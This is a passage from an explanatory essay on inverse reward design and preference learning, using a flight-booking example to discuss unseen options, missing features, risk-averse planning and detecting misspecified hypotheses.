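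AIRD records which options it displayed, but not whether Alice looked at them all. Suppose the program offers flights A, B and C, and she never scrolls down to A. She doesn't mind red-eyes, so she usually picks B and sometimes picks C by mistake. The program treats A, the best flight under both of its hypotheses, as rejected. As in the earlier query with all three flights, a choice of B barely lowers the probability it assigns to the red-eye penalty, while a choice of C raises it sharply. The occasional mistakes therefore outweigh the correct answers, and after 20 typical answers the program assigns a probability of 99.5% to a penalty that doesn't exist.

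Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors with demonstrations in four gridworlds. In some cases, the robot assumed that the person had considered more options than she had. If she had still considered the best one, the robot became less confident than it should have been, but its average regret was no higher than with the correct set. Regret rose if she had missed the best option, as in Alice's case, and was about nine times higher again if she had also considered options that the robot left out. In the worst cases, she chose the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted.

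One suggestion is that a robot should err towards assuming a large set of options. This is sensible when the set is unknown, as in ordinary IRD, but Alice's example shows that it can fail when the extra option is the best one. For discrete queries, a simpler solution is to keep lists short and require the user to view each behaviour before answering.

### Features the training environment lacks

Suppose all the flights in Alice's training search leave from her local airport. In a later search, the cheapest flight leaves from an airport two hours away. Travel time to the airport was the same for every option in training, so her answers can't reveal how much she minds the drive, whichever queries the program chooses. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and planned to address it by designing environments.

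The main attempt to extend AIRD in this direction is *risk averse batch active inverse reward design* by Panagiotis Liampas. The agent collects environments that it encounters in use and groups them into batches. It then works through each batch as follows:

1. The agent selects one discrete query for its expected information gain across all the environments in the batch.
2. The user answers it separately for each environment, because a reward function that works best in one may not work best in another.
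3. The agent updates its belief after each answer, using the result as the starting point for the next environment.
4. After a set number of queries, it carries its belief over to the next batch.

If the user's mistakes are independent, the order of the environments doesn't affect the final belief. But when Liampas replaced the separate answers with a single answer for the whole batch, based on each reward function's total performance, the belief never settled on one reward function.

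Liampas counted the updates the method needed to identify the true reward:

| Environments per batch | Queries per batch | Updates needed | Queries asked by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

The single query in the last row takes ten answers, so it isn't a fiftyfold reduction from the AIRD baseline's 50 or so queries. The method still needed substantially fewer answers, between a fifth and three fifths as many as the baseline. A program that knew the true reward simulated all the answers, so the tests don't show whether a person would find it tiring to judge the same five reward functions in ten different places.

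Another test introduced new features with each of six batches. The agent reached optimal performance after about 40 updates, which Liampas takes as evidence that it adapts quickly to unfamiliar features. But each batch had two queries and five environments, so 40 updates cover only four batches, and the features in the last two had not yet appeared. Either those features hardly mattered in the test environments, or the agent learned their weights before encountering the features.

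The second explanation is possible because the true reward came from a fixed set of candidates. When answers about familiar features leave only one candidate, the agent also adopts that candidate's weights for unfamiliar features. These weights are correct if the true reward is in the set. Otherwise they are arbitrary, and the agent has no uncertainty left to make it cautious. A fairer test would use candidates that combine each plausible weight on a new feature with each plausible weight on the old ones.

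### The price of caution

Until the agent has learned about a new feature, it can avoid plans whose reward is uncertain, as the Lavaland robots did. Liampas tried planning for the worst case among sampled reward functions, and also subtracting a multiple of the reward's variance from its average, which lowers the score of actions the reward functions disagree about.

The effect depends heavily on the multiple of the variance that is subtracted. A program that maximises expected reward buys the $6 red-eye over the $8 daytime flight, both nonstop, as long as the probability it assigns to the $3 penalty is below two thirds. If it subtracts the variance once, that limit falls to about 20%, and if it subtracts 100 times the variance, the limit is about 0.2%. The units matter too, because variance grows with the square of the reward. A multiple of 1 with prices in cents is as strict as a multiple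 of 100 with prices in dollars.

In Liampas's tests, a multiple of 1 gave the best balance of the four settings tried. While the agent was still very uncertain, its cautious plans had lower variance but earned much less reward than plans that maximised the average. Some cautious agents preferred to stay near the starting point. The loss of reward disappeared once the agent was almost sure of the true reward, when caution was no longer necessary. Caution therefore gives the agent time to ask questions, but the agent still needs to ask them.

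### Choosing where to ask

An agent can search for revealing environments instead of waiting to encounter them, as *Assisted Robust Reward Design* does with traffic scenes. This requires a plan for every sampled reward function in every candidate scene. The current best guess at the reward function tended to fail in the chosen scenes, although the method does not search for failures directly. Some of these failures, such as narrowly missing another car, broke none of the researchers' seven driving rules, so counting violations would have missed them.

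Tung and colleagues tested such a search in three simulated tasks, varying the wind, the objects on a table or the road surfaces depending on the task. Without the search, the robot learned more slowly or ended up less accurate in all three. A robot that explored around its current best guess in a fixed environment stopped improving after roughly eight questions. An earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), found that learning in designed environments helped the inferred rewards carry over to new environments in a gridworld and on street maps.

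Alice's program could do the same with an imaginary search that includes a flight from the distant airport, since she can compare flights that don't exist. But someone must first give the program a feature for the drive and let it vary, just as a search over road surfaces can produce lava only if lava is one of the surfaces. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* works best when the scenes available during development cover everything the car will meet in use, and the paper warns that the car may otherwise fail in unexpected ways.

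### When every hypothesis is wrong

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with each other, so an agent that uses it can become nearly certain of one that explains the answers badly. This happened when AIRD assumed a linear reward and ended with low entropy but high regret.

Suppose Alice once had a terrible flight with the airline that operates flight A, and would now pay $10 to avoid that airline. Red-eyes don't bother her. The program has no feature for airlines and includes only the two usual hypotheses. When it asks her to choose between A and C, she picks C 88% of the time, and she may well do so three times in a row. Each choice of C is unlikely under both hypotheses, but less so under the one with the $3 red-eye penalty, so the probability the program assigns to that hypothesis rises from 50% to 98%. But even under that hypothesis, the probability of three choices of C in a row was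 only 0.6%.

The program could detect the problem by checking how well its best hypothesis predicted the answers. Asking her to compare A and B would be an even clearer test. Both hypotheses predict that she picks A 88% of the time, but because of the airline she would pick B 95% of the time. AIRD would never ask this question, because a question has zero expected information gain when the hypotheses agree about the answer. An agent therefore has to ask a few questions on which its hypotheses agree to test whether they are all wrong.

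In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot infer β together with the reward, so that its belief also indicates whether any hypothesis fits the person's behaviour. A hypothesis that explains the behaviour well gets a high β. If none does, the behaviour looks almost random under all of them, and the most probable β is low for every hypothesis. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input.

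In Alice's case, suppose the program starts by giving equal probability to β = 0.5 and β = 0 (random answers). After the same three choices of C, it assigns 98% probability to β = 0 and only 51% to the red-eye penalty. The program correctly learns almost nothing about red-eyes from these answers, and the high probability of β = 0 is a clear sign that something is wrong.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm carrying a cup. In one example, a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, but the robot's hypotheses covered only efficiency and the distances to a table and a laptop. The robot's belief ended up spread across all the hypotheses at the lowest values of β. In another example, a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, but the robot could learn only about its distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot wrongly changed the weight on that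 distance and began to oscillate. With an estimated β, it mostly ignored the pushes and moved smoothly.

Using this check in AIRD would require scaling the hypotheses' weight vectors to the same length, as Bobu and colleagues do. The choice model depends on β multiplied by the reward, so halving every weight has the same effect as halving β. AIRD's vectors vary in length, so a hypothesis with small weights could make a reliable user with an unknown motive look like an ordinary user with weak preferences.

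A low β can result from a careless user or a missing hypothesis. A calibration round with a known reward function, like the one Ghosal and colleagues used, could help tell these causes apart. If Alice answers reliably there but seems random in the real task, a hypothesis is probably missing. Repeating a question also helps, since a careless user will often change her answer, while Alice will keep avoiding the same airline.

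The check can still miss errors. Bobu and colleagues point out that the robot may treat a missing hypothesis as slight noise, especially when it has so many hypotheses that one fits almost any single input. The robot may need many varied inputs before no hypothesis fits them all. Their experiments used only a few features, far fewer than AIRD's tests.

Once the user has identified a missing feature, the agent can add it partway through by recalculating its belief from all the earlier answers with the new feature included, as *Assisted Robust Reward Design* describes. If Alice's program adds the airline as a feature, with a possible penalty of $0 or $10, her three choices of C give a 99.6% probability that she is avoiding the airline, and the probability of the red-eye penalty falls from 98% to 57%. This recalculation requires the full trajectories the agent showed her, because stored totals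 for the old features don't include the new one.
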